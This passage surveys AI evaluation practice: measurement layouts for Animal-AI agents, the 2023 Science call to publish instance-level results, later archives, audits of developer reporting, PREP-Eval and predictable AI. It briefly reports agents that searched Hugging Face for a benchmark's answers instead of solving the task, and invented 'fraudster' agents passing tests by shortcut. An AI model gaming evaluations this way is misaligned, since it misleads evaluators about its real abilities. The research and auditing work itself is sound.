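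Each ability is measured in the same units as the demand it meets. Juohmaru's estimated navigation ability was 2.5, on a scale where the most distant food was at 5.3. If side bias is ignored, its navigation success would be 82% for food in front at distance 1 and 18% at distance 4. If the food at distance 4 started behind the agent, the effective distance would be 6 and success would fall to 3%.

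### Results on the competition agents

Burden and colleagues fitted this layout to the results of the 68 agents on 69 simple tasks. Agents with nearly equal scores could have different estimated profiles. Redstone Blockchain AI passed 58% of the tasks and jinrohs 57%, but jinrohs had higher estimated navigation ability (2.98 against 1.84) and lower estimated visual ability (1.02 against 1.55, on a scale up to 1.9). The uncertainties in the two navigation estimates were large (1.10 and 0.68), so 69 pass-or-fail results were too few to be sure of the difference.

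They judged predictions on held-out tasks by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The layout predicted results better than each agent's own average did for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. It had no such advantage for the strongest agents, perhaps partly because the formulas, as printed, cap visual success at 87%, even for the largest food and an agent with maximum visual ability. Some agents passed 99% of the tasks.

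### The object-permanence experiment

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues could not check the estimated profiles directly. They ran a second experiment with invented agents, splitting into two teams. Team A made up 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on 2,188 instances. Team B built a layout and tried to recover the profiles without knowing what Team A had specified.

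The instances came from a larger collection of object-permanence tests in Animal-AI. In some, food dropped behind one of three screens, as in a test for primates, or into one of up to 12 holes. Others recreated an experiment on day-old chicks, in which the lights go out while the food rolls behind a screen. Control tasks had similar ramps and hazards but kept the food visible.

Team B's layout had seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. The demand on memory was the number of seconds the food was out of sight. The demand on object permanence was that time multiplied by the number of possible hiding places. The layout multiplied the success probabilities for memory and object permanence, then multiplied the result by those for navigation and vision. An invented agent with a memory of 4.4 and an object permanence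 of 12 shows how the demands separate the two abilities:

| Food | Memory | Object permanence | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden for 2 seconds, 3 places | 92% | over 99% | 91% |
| Hidden for 4 seconds, 1 place | 60% | over 99% | 60% |
| Hidden for 4 seconds, 5 places | 60% | under 1% | under 1% |

Adding hiding places doesn't increase the memory demand, so the drop in success rate from 60% to almost zero suggests a problem with object permanence. If the agent also fetches visible food over the same ramps, poor navigation can't explain the failures.

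Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. They were best at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent, such as trouble with lava. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered abilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built only from features in the layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
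| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.28 is large. If the true abilities had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every agent would have given an error of 0.29.

The layout did better at prediction. On held-out instances, it had a lower Brier score than the agent's own average for 21 of the 30 agents, an equal score for four and a higher score for five. The mean scores across all agents were 0.13 for the layout and 0.18 for the baseline, which is weak because it gives every instance the same forecast. Burden and colleagues did not compare the layout with an ordinary machine-learning model given the same annotations, such as the decision tree from "Not a Number". They argued that the layout would keep its accuracy if the mix of easy and hard instances changed, but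 did not test this.

A layout could also predict an agent's results well from a wrong explanation of its behaviour. Team A had designed agent 23 to pass the three-screen tests and fail the other object-permanence tests. Team B's layout did not include the type of test, so the team concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The three-screen tests happened to have no platforms, and Team B's predictions for this agent were almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the baseline.

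Team B did worst with two agents that Team A called fraudsters, crediting both with object permanence. The agents had none and went to where they had last seen the food. This rule works on every test except some of those based on the chick experiment, and only 36 of the instances were chick tests that required object permanence. Burden and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the chick tests when an agent does well on everything else, but an evaluator would have to suspect that an agent was using such a rule to know which tests to weight more heavily.

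These errors show how much the method depends on the expert who builds the layout. For each new kind of task, someone has to decide which abilities matter and how they combine, then annotate every instance with its demands. Team B knew the tests well but still left out features that mattered, including the colour of the screens, which Team A had used to make two agents fail. Burden and colleagues called the need for detailed domain knowledge and good test batteries the biggest challenge. All their evidence came from agents in a simulated arena, half of it from agents whose behaviour they had written themselves.

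### Later use, including on language models

The 2019 agents' scores are no guide to current systems, but researchers have continued to use both the arena and the method. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe a new version of the arena with buttons and food dispensers, which they used to test a newer reinforcement-learning agent, Dreamer-v3. They also cite a 2024 study by Mecattaf and others that used the arena to test language models that can process images. *Beyond the high score* (2025) applies measurement layouts to the prosocial abilities of agents in groups.

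In August 2026, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues) extended the method to text benchmarks, using measurement layouts to profile six AI systems on 19,535 questions. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, replaced the human annotators. They followed written rubrics to rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5, a technique from the general-scales work of 2025. A general formula replaced the hand-built network. It combines the margins between ability and demand using a rule that can range from a plain average, where strengths offset weaknesses, to a minimum, where the largest shortfall determines the result.

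Automation removed most of the labour but made triangulation harder. The designers of the object-permanence tests could build a control task that changed only one demand. But ordinary benchmark questions that are demanding in one way tend to be demanding in several, so the layout provides little basis for telling the abilities apart. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings did not agree, then merged the other 16 into eight broader ones.

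## The 2023 call in Science to publish instance-level results

Few AI researchers release a full record of results like the one behind "Not a Number". In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) called on the whole field to start doing so. Their article, which reports no experiment, appeared in April 2023 in the Policy Forum of Science, a section for arguments about policy. Seven of the sixteen authors worked in Cambridge or Valencia, and three worked at Google or DeepMind.

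The 2023 *Science* paper objects that aggregate scores hide the situations in which a system fails, and that researchers rarely release the instance-level results (the system's output and score on each test question) that would reveal them. Outsiders then have to trust the published average or pay to run the tests again, which costs more as systems and benchmarks grow.

### What an average can hide

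Their main example is Face++, a Chinese company's program that labels photographs of faces as male or female. It was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The figures come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited three commercial systems using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

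*Gender Shades* reports that Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. An analyst who looked at sex or skin type alone would therefore have underestimated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

The average also depends on whose faces are in the test. Face++ scored 95.3% on light-skinned faces, so testing it only on those would halve its error rate. Burnell and colleagues exaggerate, though, when they say accuracy would "skyrocket". In Adience, an older benchmark, 86% of the subjects were lighter-skinned, and with that mix Face++ should score about 94%.

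Averaging across tasks adds another problem, because a plain average treats every task as equally important. In the BIG-bench collection, a task about understanding sports counts as much towards the overall score as one about causal reasoning.

A high average can also come from a trick that won't work elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but had learned to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source.

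The paper's medical example is a breast-screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain these misses. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the system, but the case-by-case results would give it a reason to use both. Someone had already examined those results, so the example supports the first complaint but not the second.

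Burnell applied the argument to language models in an interview for VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*. ChatGPT's 90th-percentile score on the US bar exam is not enough to decide whether to trust the model with legal work, because the questions it failed might be the important or common ones.

Even full instance-level results would miss some biases. In the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, Anthony Cohn, another co-author, gives the example of a system that decides on credit card applications. It could be very accurate on a dataset of past decisions and still be biased against a minority. If the past decisions were biased, the system would be marked correct for every biased decision it copied, and the instance-level results would not show these decisions as failures.

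### A worked example

Suppose two systems have to find the name of a drug in eight messages from patients to a clinic:

| Message | Language | Length | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | English | short | right | wrong |
| 2 | English | short | right | wrong |
| 3 | English | long | right | wrong |
| 4 | English | long | right | wrong |
| 5 | Spanish | short | wrong | right |
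| 6 | Spanish | short | wrong | right |
| 7 | Spanish | long | wrong | right |
| 8 | Spanish | long | wrong | right |
| Score | | | 50% | 50% |

From the averages, the clinic could only predict that either system had an even chance of getting any message right. From the rows, it could infer that A can handle English and B Spanish, and that length makes no difference. If the pattern holds and nine in ten of the clinic's messages are in Spanish, A will get about 10% of them right and B about 90%.

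The rows also show that a clinic could get all eight messages right by giving the English ones to A and the Spanish ones to B. If both systems had failed on the same four messages, each would still have scored 50%, but using both would not have helped.

Other researchers could use the table to answer questions its makers never asked. For example, someone who suspected that misspelt drug names cause errors could read the messages, add a column for spelling and check, without running either system again.

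### Where the 4% figure comes from

The article's only figure for how rarely researchers release instance-level results is that 4% of papers in top AI venues "fully report the evaluation results". The figure comes from *State of the Art*, in which Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) surveyed whether AI papers contain enough documentation for other teams to reproduce the work. They took 100 papers from each of the 2013 and 2016 meetings of IJCAI and the 2014 and 2016 meetings of AAAI, both leading conferences. They set aside 75 papers without an empirical study and checked the other 325 against 16 yes-or-no questions.

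One question was "Are the results shared?" Gundersen, Gil and Aha (2018) explain in *On Reproducible AI* that "results" meant the relevant intermediate and final output of the AI program, and they report that 4% of the papers, or about 13, shared it. A table of averages evidently didn't count, since nearly every empirical paper has one.

The survey therefore measured something close to the release of instance-level results, but "fully report" is a stronger claim than its question supports. The article also calls the survey recent, although the papers in it were seven to ten years old by 2023. They predate the current kind of language model, and the sample excluded the reports and press releases in which companies announce their systems. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 2% to 6%.

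Sharing habits may also have changed between the survey and 2023. Only 8% of the surveyed papers shared the code for their method. In a later magazine column, Gundersen cites a finding that about 75% of submissions to two other conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, included code after the organisers introduced a voluntary checklist. The conferences differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the 4% still held in 2023. Burnell and colleagues say that instance-level results were still rare on the main platforms for sharing code and data, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but they give no count.

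Only about a third of the papers in the survey shared their test data, and according to Gundersen and colleagues only one shared its training, validation and test data together with its results. Without the test items, an outsider trying to reanalyse the results can learn little from a list of right and wrong answers.

### The guidelines and who could enforce them

Burnell and colleagues recommend four practices:

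1. Break results down by the features of the task that theory or earlier evidence suggests will affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Build benchmarks that test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each instance with its features.
3. Publish everything recorded about each system on each instance, such as success or failure, response time and the steps it took.
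4. Publish information about each test instance, including the correct answer and the feature labels.

The third practice, publishing the results, requires no theory of what makes a task hard. Outsiders who can obtain the test items can work out their features themselves, even if nobody has labelled them. But they can't analyse situations the benchmark leaves out. Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of a large dataset, which doesn't guarantee coverage. If the clinic's eight messages had all been in English, publishing the results would not have revealed A's weakness in Spanish.

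The article suggests that journals and conferences could include instance-level results in their reporting guidelines and relax their page limits, and that reviewers could ask for missing breakdowns. Each set of results could have its own identifier, so that researchers who reuse it can credit the people who produced it. Funders could require grant recipients to release their instance-level results. Policymakers could add breakdowns to standards such as MINIMAR, a proposed reporting standard for medical AI. Burnell and colleagues cite HELM, a benchmark for language models, as evidence that sharing is feasible, because its developers released instance-level results for a variety of models.

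The article proposes only that companies be encouraged to share results whenever they publish a preprint or press release about an evaluation. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a company that doesn't need a grant or a journal publication can ignore most of the other pressures. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, accepts in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study*, a news item about the article, that new publication practices can't do everything when industry does so much of the development. Mitchell suggests that the next step might be regulatory approval like that required for medical products. Government evaluators have since published reporting advice, including *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry department.

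### Costs and reasons for withholding results

Burnell and colleagues concede that labelling instances is laborious and that choosing the features takes expertise. For *Gender Shades*, three people labelled 1,270 photographs for only two features, sex and skin type, and a dermatologist then made the final decision on skin type.

Breakdowns also divide the data into small groups. IJB-A, another older face benchmark, covered 500 people, only about 22 of them darker-skinned women. An error rate of 34.5% measured on 22 faces has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. For the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the newer set, the margin is under 6 points.

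An analyst who tries many breakdowns will find some patterns by chance. If a system got four of the clinic's eight messages right at random, its successes would have a 1 in 35 chance of splitting perfectly by language, in one direction or the other. If the analyst tried 20 unrelated features that each divided the messages in half, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by coincidence would be about 44%.

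The article's remedies are large and diverse test sets, statistical corrections for the number of comparisons, and, where possible, a list of features chosen in advance. It also recommends using regression or deep learning to discover which features predict performance, but this brings back the problem of chance patterns unless the analyst checks those features on fresh data.

The authors accept that privacy or practical constraints will sometimes rule out release. The breast-screening study they use as an example had already caused a dispute over openness. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) argued that the lack of code and details of the method undermined the study's scientific value. McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) replied that releasing patient data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. A hospital could publish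 a list of hits and misses without the images at much less risk, but outsiders could not use it to look for what the missed cancers had in common.

Burnell and colleagues also note that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up work before them. Yet the paper says that in most of the field, more detailed reporting is a "win-win" for developers and the wider community. A developer can get most of the benefit by analyzing the results privately, which will reveal the same weaknesses without the embarrassment. Publishing them benefits the public but leaves the developer with much of the risk, which is a better argument for requiring publication than for encouraging it.

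The article does not discuss the risk that test items will leak into training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, so if an evaluator posts the questions and correct answers there, as the fourth guideline recommends, a later model may learn them and score higher without any gain in ability.

This is a serious objection to publishing the items, but a weaker one to publishing the results. An evaluator could release each system's score on each numbered item and the feature labels, but keep the items' text private until the benchmark is retired. In the clinic example, the table would still show the split by language, although outsiders couldn't add the column for spelling. The evaluator would have to be careful with full outputs, because a model's answer often repeats the question. Burnell and colleagues suggest generating test items automatically to improve coverage,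 which could also let the evaluator publish one set and test the next system on another.

The same compromise would suit tests of dangerous capabilities, where the contents can be hazardous. A correct answer to a question about making a pathogen more infectious should stay private, but an evaluator could still publish how much expertise each question required and which ones the system got right.

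## How far the call has been followed, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026, public archives held tens of millions of instance-level results for AI models. Academic and volunteer projects built most of these archives. The companies that develop the leading models still report mainly averages, and audits from 2025 and 2026 found that they often also leave out the settings used to produce those averages.

### What is now public

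Later archives reuse item data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and instance-level records from HELM, the Stanford benchmark suite that Burnell and colleagues had cited as a precedent. The large public leaderboards are weaker at reporting how they ran each test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers.

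*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Its format has fields for the original question, the exact prompt the model received, the model's settings, the response and the score. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, at Stanford, is larger, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks. However, it averages only about 11 responses per item, compared with about 67 in OpenEval, so item response theory gives less certain estimates of item difficulty.

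Every Eval Ever is a shared file format with a public repository that held more than 200,000 aggregate results in May 2026. Instance-level results go in a companion file, which contributors may leave out. They may also leave most other fields blank. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* defends this choice as a way to keep valuable data in the system, but the missing information makes many records hard to interpret. On average across the repository's 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

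An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools, so the full record of one instance is a long transcript. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, and released every log. The tasks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, but not cybersecurity, where transcripts would be most informative about dangerous capabilities.

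The UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, Inspect, has made such records easier to keep. It logs each run sample by sample in a format other tools can read. Every Eval Ever converts Inspect logs, and *Transect* (2026), a program for studying long agent runs, lets a user select one sample and compare repeated attempts at it. Volunteers and researchers maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect.

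An evaluator using Inspect can still keep every log private. Transect's users need the original transcripts to produce a report with excerpts, so if the evaluator releases only a table of scores, outsiders can't read what the agent did.

### What the released data revealed

The OpenEval paper describes a fault that an average score would hide. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, has 1,000 questions on basic deduction. A typical question gives the facts that wolves fear mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the model must work out what Emily fears. The analysts grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the answer.

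Three groups emerged, and they largely matched the answers. Some models seem to have favoured particular animals, perhaps because wolves are more commonly feared than mice, and they gained marks whenever a favoured animal was the correct answer. Reading the questions would not have revealed the problem, since each one is a sound deduction problem.

The same paper uses 66 models from before November 2023 to look for faulty questions in MMLU. For each question, the analysts correlated the models' scores on it with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. Question 496 separated strong models from weak ones well, with a correlation of 0.84. Questions 55 and 374 had correlations near zero or negative, and models that did well elsewhere tended to do worse on them. Such questions may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. The Valencian group found corrupted labels by the same sign. MMLU-Pro,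 a later, expert-reviewed version, had far fewer of these questions but still some.

Instance-level records can also explain why two evaluators disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each score with the official one:

- On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched. The rest of the difference was consistent with randomness in the models' answers.
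- On a test of synthetic reasoning, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers that had each scored zero. The rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.
- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had used different questions, although both followed the same HELM recipe. A change in the order of the data's rows was responsible.

A reader who saw only the averages would have known that the scores differed but would have had to guess why. Pythia's official score of zero on the reasoning test resulted from a fault in how someone had served the model, and did not measure its ability to reason.

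Kapoor and colleagues had to correct their own results after using a language model to search the logs from four of their benchmarks. They found that one agent for an airline customer-service test had benefited from leaked data, and they excluded it after they had already paid for the runs. They also found that other agents had searched Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, or had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

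Evaluators can also use item data to shorten a test. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, an item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a system's ability, where a is the item's slope and P is the system's chance of success. When P is one half, an item with slope 3 gives 2.25 and an item with slope 1 gives 0.25, so it takes nine of the second to match one of the first. A slope-1 item that the system passes 99% of the time gives only 0.01, so an evaluator loses almost nothing by dropping it. Shorter tests could save considerable money, since Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

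### What developers report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings for these pairs, and the developers reported 0.0%.

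These figures cover only what databases have collected from the public record, so a setting that a developer mentioned in a long PDF may count as missing if nobody copied it into a database. The audit therefore probably overstates how much developers conceal, though it is a fair guide to what another researcher can readily use. Independent checks are also rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement.

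For dangerous capabilities, the most detailed audit covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared them with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so there are 23 to meet. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met for at least one evaluation. But the best single evaluation in the o3 report met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

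None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. For instance, none printed an example question or stated concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The reports predate the standard, though, and the auditors had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

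One of their cases shows how much a test's settings can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. Models had to pick one correct answer in that version. When SecureBio, which made the test, later required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between the two models. Item-by-item results from that version might not have revealed the improvement either, so releasing them doesn't remove the need to describe the test.

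Reporting had not changed much by the end of 2025, judging by the cards for models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain in *PREP-Eval* that these cards contain very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. None of these audits checked the system cards of 2026 for item-by-item results. They also measured different things from the survey behind the Science article's 4% figure, so they can't show whether it has risen.

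Even a report that fully complied with STREAM would fall short of the 2023 article's recommendations. Under the standard, a report should give the number of items, an example item with an answer, the grading method, a comparison with human performance and a measure of uncertainty, but it need not give the result on each item. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Carro and colleagues describe it, requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks and to draw on independent sources of information when designing them. A company could meet these requirements without publishing any item-level data. Hernández-Orallo supported the code and twice submitted suggestions for improving it.

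### The case for withholding test items

In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed that benchmark makers encrypt test questions or restrict access to them, rather than post them as plain text, to keep them from contaminating training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* rejects this proposal, arguing that secrecy favours whoever owns the data, while open items and results help more researchers detect contamination.

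That reply is only partly convincing, because detecting a leak doesn't repair the benchmark. Even if a developer keeps the questions out of the training data, a model with web access can also look up a published answer key during the test, as the agents did on Hugging Face. An evaluator can block the relevant sites, but then has to check the logs for other copies.

Commercial secrecy mostly concerns elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold these details because the information is commercially valuable or could help attackers. In tests of biological or chemical knowledge, both the questions and the results can be hazardous, since an attacker who knew which steps a model handles reliably would know where to use it.

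Developers have several options between releasing a full benchmark and disclosing nothing. The simplest is to publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI has done this before, and that a single question carries much less risk of contamination than a whole benchmark. The Claude 4 report describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gives no example, so readers can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the planning of a difficult procedure.

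An evaluator could also publish success rates by type of question without showing any questions, but small groups are again a problem. If the evaluator split the 33 questions evenly into four types, the margin of error on a 50% success rate would grow from about ±17 percentage points to about ±35, so readers would learn little about where the model is weak.

Trusted access avoids that problem because a chosen outsider sees everything. Several developers already share details with government institutes, and Reed and colleagues recommend that a third party check the elicitation and publicly vouch for it. The public then has to judge how much to trust that endorsement, which is hard without knowing the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found in *Audit Cards* that most evaluation reports omit this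 information.

Delayed release is attractive for ordinary benchmarks because they quickly become too easy. MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, but many of its questions were already easy for models released after June 2024. Once a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, publishing its questions does little harm, and researchers could still use them to check earlier claims. Delay helps much less with hazardous questions, which may stay hazardous after every model can answer them.

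### PREP-Eval

Instance-level results cannot reveal a test that a developer ran and left out. If a company runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the four best results, it can release every answer from those four and still mislead its readers. PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, addresses this problem. Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two of their co-authors on the Science article wrote it with six others.

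Its central device is preregistration, which is common in medicine and psychology. Researchers deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, so that others can later compare what they did with what they intended. PREP-Eval builds this into six phases, modelled on a procedure for data-mining projects from the late 1990s:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation, what it will measure and what would count as success.
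2. Choose the tests, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run pilot tests, then collect the full data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis, quantify the uncertainty and look into unusual results.
6. Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Evaluators may change their plans or explore the data freely, provided they say so. Under the protocol, they should also name the main quantity they want to estimate. This can be more than a benchmark average; it might be a set of abilities that predicts success on new tasks, in keeping with the Cambridge group's other work. For red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, Carro and colleagues want evaluators to estimate how likely and how serious failures are, rather than list as many as possible.

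The protocol is weaker as a safeguard than as a planning tool. The preregistration can stay private, and a plan that only the developer can see does not protect outsiders against selective reporting, though one lodged with a regulator or an independent reviewer would give some protection. The final report can also stay private, and the protocol does not require the release of instance-level results. Carro and colleagues say that a repository of preregistrations and detailed results will be needed, but leave open who should run it.

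There is also little evidence yet of what the protocol achieves. Carro and colleagues work through six examples, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods and a choice between two face-recognition systems. Five apply the protocol to existing studies after the fact and the sixth is hypothetical, so none could show that preregistration changed an evaluation's outcome. They also say that PREP-Eval is unsuitable for very short timelines and for studies of how much an AI system improves a person's performance. Both exclusions matter for dangerous capabilities, because companies sometimes test new models in a hurry, and testing for these capabilities can involve measuring how much a model helps novices with laboratory work.

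### Credit and influence

Some later projects cite the Science article on this point. Batzner and colleagues cite it to explain why their format has room for per-sample data. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation summaries, used the article as one of seven starting points for its review of reporting problems. These citations show that people building reporting tools know the article, but they don't show that it changed what they built.

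Other work clearly has separate origins. HELM, for example, predates the article. The OpenEval paper makes nearly the same demand as the article without citing it, and bases its argument on educational and psychological testing. But it may not be wholly independent of the Cambridge group. Batzner and colleagues list Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia as an author of the OpenEval paper, and Hernández-Orallo visited Xie in 2024 in connection with a research project.

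Preregistration has a similarly mixed history. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the UK AI Security Institute was already using it in 2024. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, preregistered its methods on the Open Science Framework, a long-established repository. Evaluation Cards cites PREP-Eval, but this is not a sign of outside uptake, because Anka Reuel is an author of both papers. Evaluation Cards also has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks in its audit. Because the field was new, this is weak evidence of how common preregistration is.

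The group's most direct route to influence may be its people. Wout Schellaert, second author of the Science article and a co-author of PREP-Eval, now works at the EU AI Office, as does Carlos Mougan, another PREP-Eval co-author. The PREP-Eval paper says its authors write in a personal capacity, and their authorship does not mean the Office has adopted the protocol.

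## Predictable AI: forecasting where a system will fail, 2023 to 2025

Instance-level results record a system's past failures, but users mostly want to know where it will fail next. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fifteen researchers, mostly from Cambridge or Valencia, proposed a research field devoted to such forecasts. They argued that people should be able to anticipate, before using an AI system, whether it will succeed and whether it will be safe, and that such predictability should take priority over average performance. According to Hernández-Orallo, the paper later appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

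The paper's main example is six imaginary self-driving cars, each with a success rate of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Both features matter for cars C and D, and cars E and F show no obvious pattern. The owner of car A could look at a map, drive the difficult roads themselves and leave the rest to the car. The owner of car F would never know when to take the wheel, even though the two cars fail equally often.

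The forecast doesn't have to cover everything the system will do. People who ask a model for a marketing speech may want the wording to surprise them, but they would still like to know beforehand whether the speech will be offensive. The paper calls the outcome to be forecast a validity indicator, which can be any measurable result, such as correctness, safety, cost or response time.

### Defining unpredictability

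The definition involves a base system, which does the task, and a predictor, which returns a probability that the result will be valid. The predictor does not have to solve the task itself. It receives information about the instance, the base system and perhaps the user.

The general definition also covers long-range forecasts, such as how a model that nobody has trained yet will score. For a single system with no memory of earlier requests, it reduces to

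Q = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in F, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here i is the instance, s the system and u the user. V is the validity indicator, and v is its actual value, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. S is a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, that penalises bad forecasts. F is the set of predictors that fit a fixed budget of data, computing power or input features. Unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average error that any predictor in F can achieve.

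Suppose car A always succeeds on straight roads, which make up 62.5% of its journeys, and always fails on winding ones. A predictor that knows the road forecasts 100% or 0% and has a Brier score of 0. A predictor that knows nothing about the road can do no better than forecast 62.5% every time, which scores

0.625 × (1 − 0.625)² + 0.375 × (0 − 0.625)² = 0.234

If car F's result is pure chance on every road, its best possible score is 0.234 however much the predictor knows. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.234 can't tell whether the failures are random or follow a pattern that the predictor lacked the information or power to find.

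The paper then defines the validity envelope, the conditions under which a user can rely on the system. It is the largest part of the distribution of cases where the expected validity is at least ω and the prediction error is at most σ. With ω = 0.95 and σ = 0.05, car A's envelope is the straight roads, and car F has none. The bound on error is needed because the expected validity comes from the predictor, which may be overconfident. A predictor that forecast 99% for every journey would satisfy the bound on validity for any of the cars, but its Brier score would be 0.37.

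The definition is too broad because it allows the region to be any set of cases, even one chosen after the results are known. For example, if a car's result on each route is fixed but follows no pattern, a predictor that always forecasts success is exactly right on the routes where the car succeeds. Those routes would count as an envelope, although nobody could have identified them in advance. The idea is useful only if the forecasts determine which cases are included, as they do in the benchmark the group built in 2025.

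### Why predictability is not enough

A system that always fails is useless but perfectly predictable, because a predictor that forecasts a 0% chance of success every time has a Brier score of 0. The paper therefore recommends looking for systems that no rival beats on both expected validity and predictability, or using a measure that combines the two.

Making a system simpler doesn't necessarily make its failures easier to predict. A very simple program might give every patient the same diagnosis. Anyone could predict its output, but they would have to diagnose the patients to predict when it would be right.

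The paper's example of the trade-off is doubtful. It describes Sparklemotion, one of the agents in the Animal-AI competition, as more accurate but much less predictable than Juohmaru. But Juohmaru also had the higher success rate on the tasks that Burden and colleagues analysed, so those tasks would not show a trade-off. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. On problems from a mathematics competition, its Brier score generally improved throughout training, while its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

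How much accuracy a user should give up for predictability depends on what happens to the cases the predictor rejects. If a human driver can take over on winding roads, car A may be better than a car that fails at random on 5% of all journeys. If nobody can take over, car A's owner cannot make 37.5% of journeys.

### People, the system itself, or an assessor

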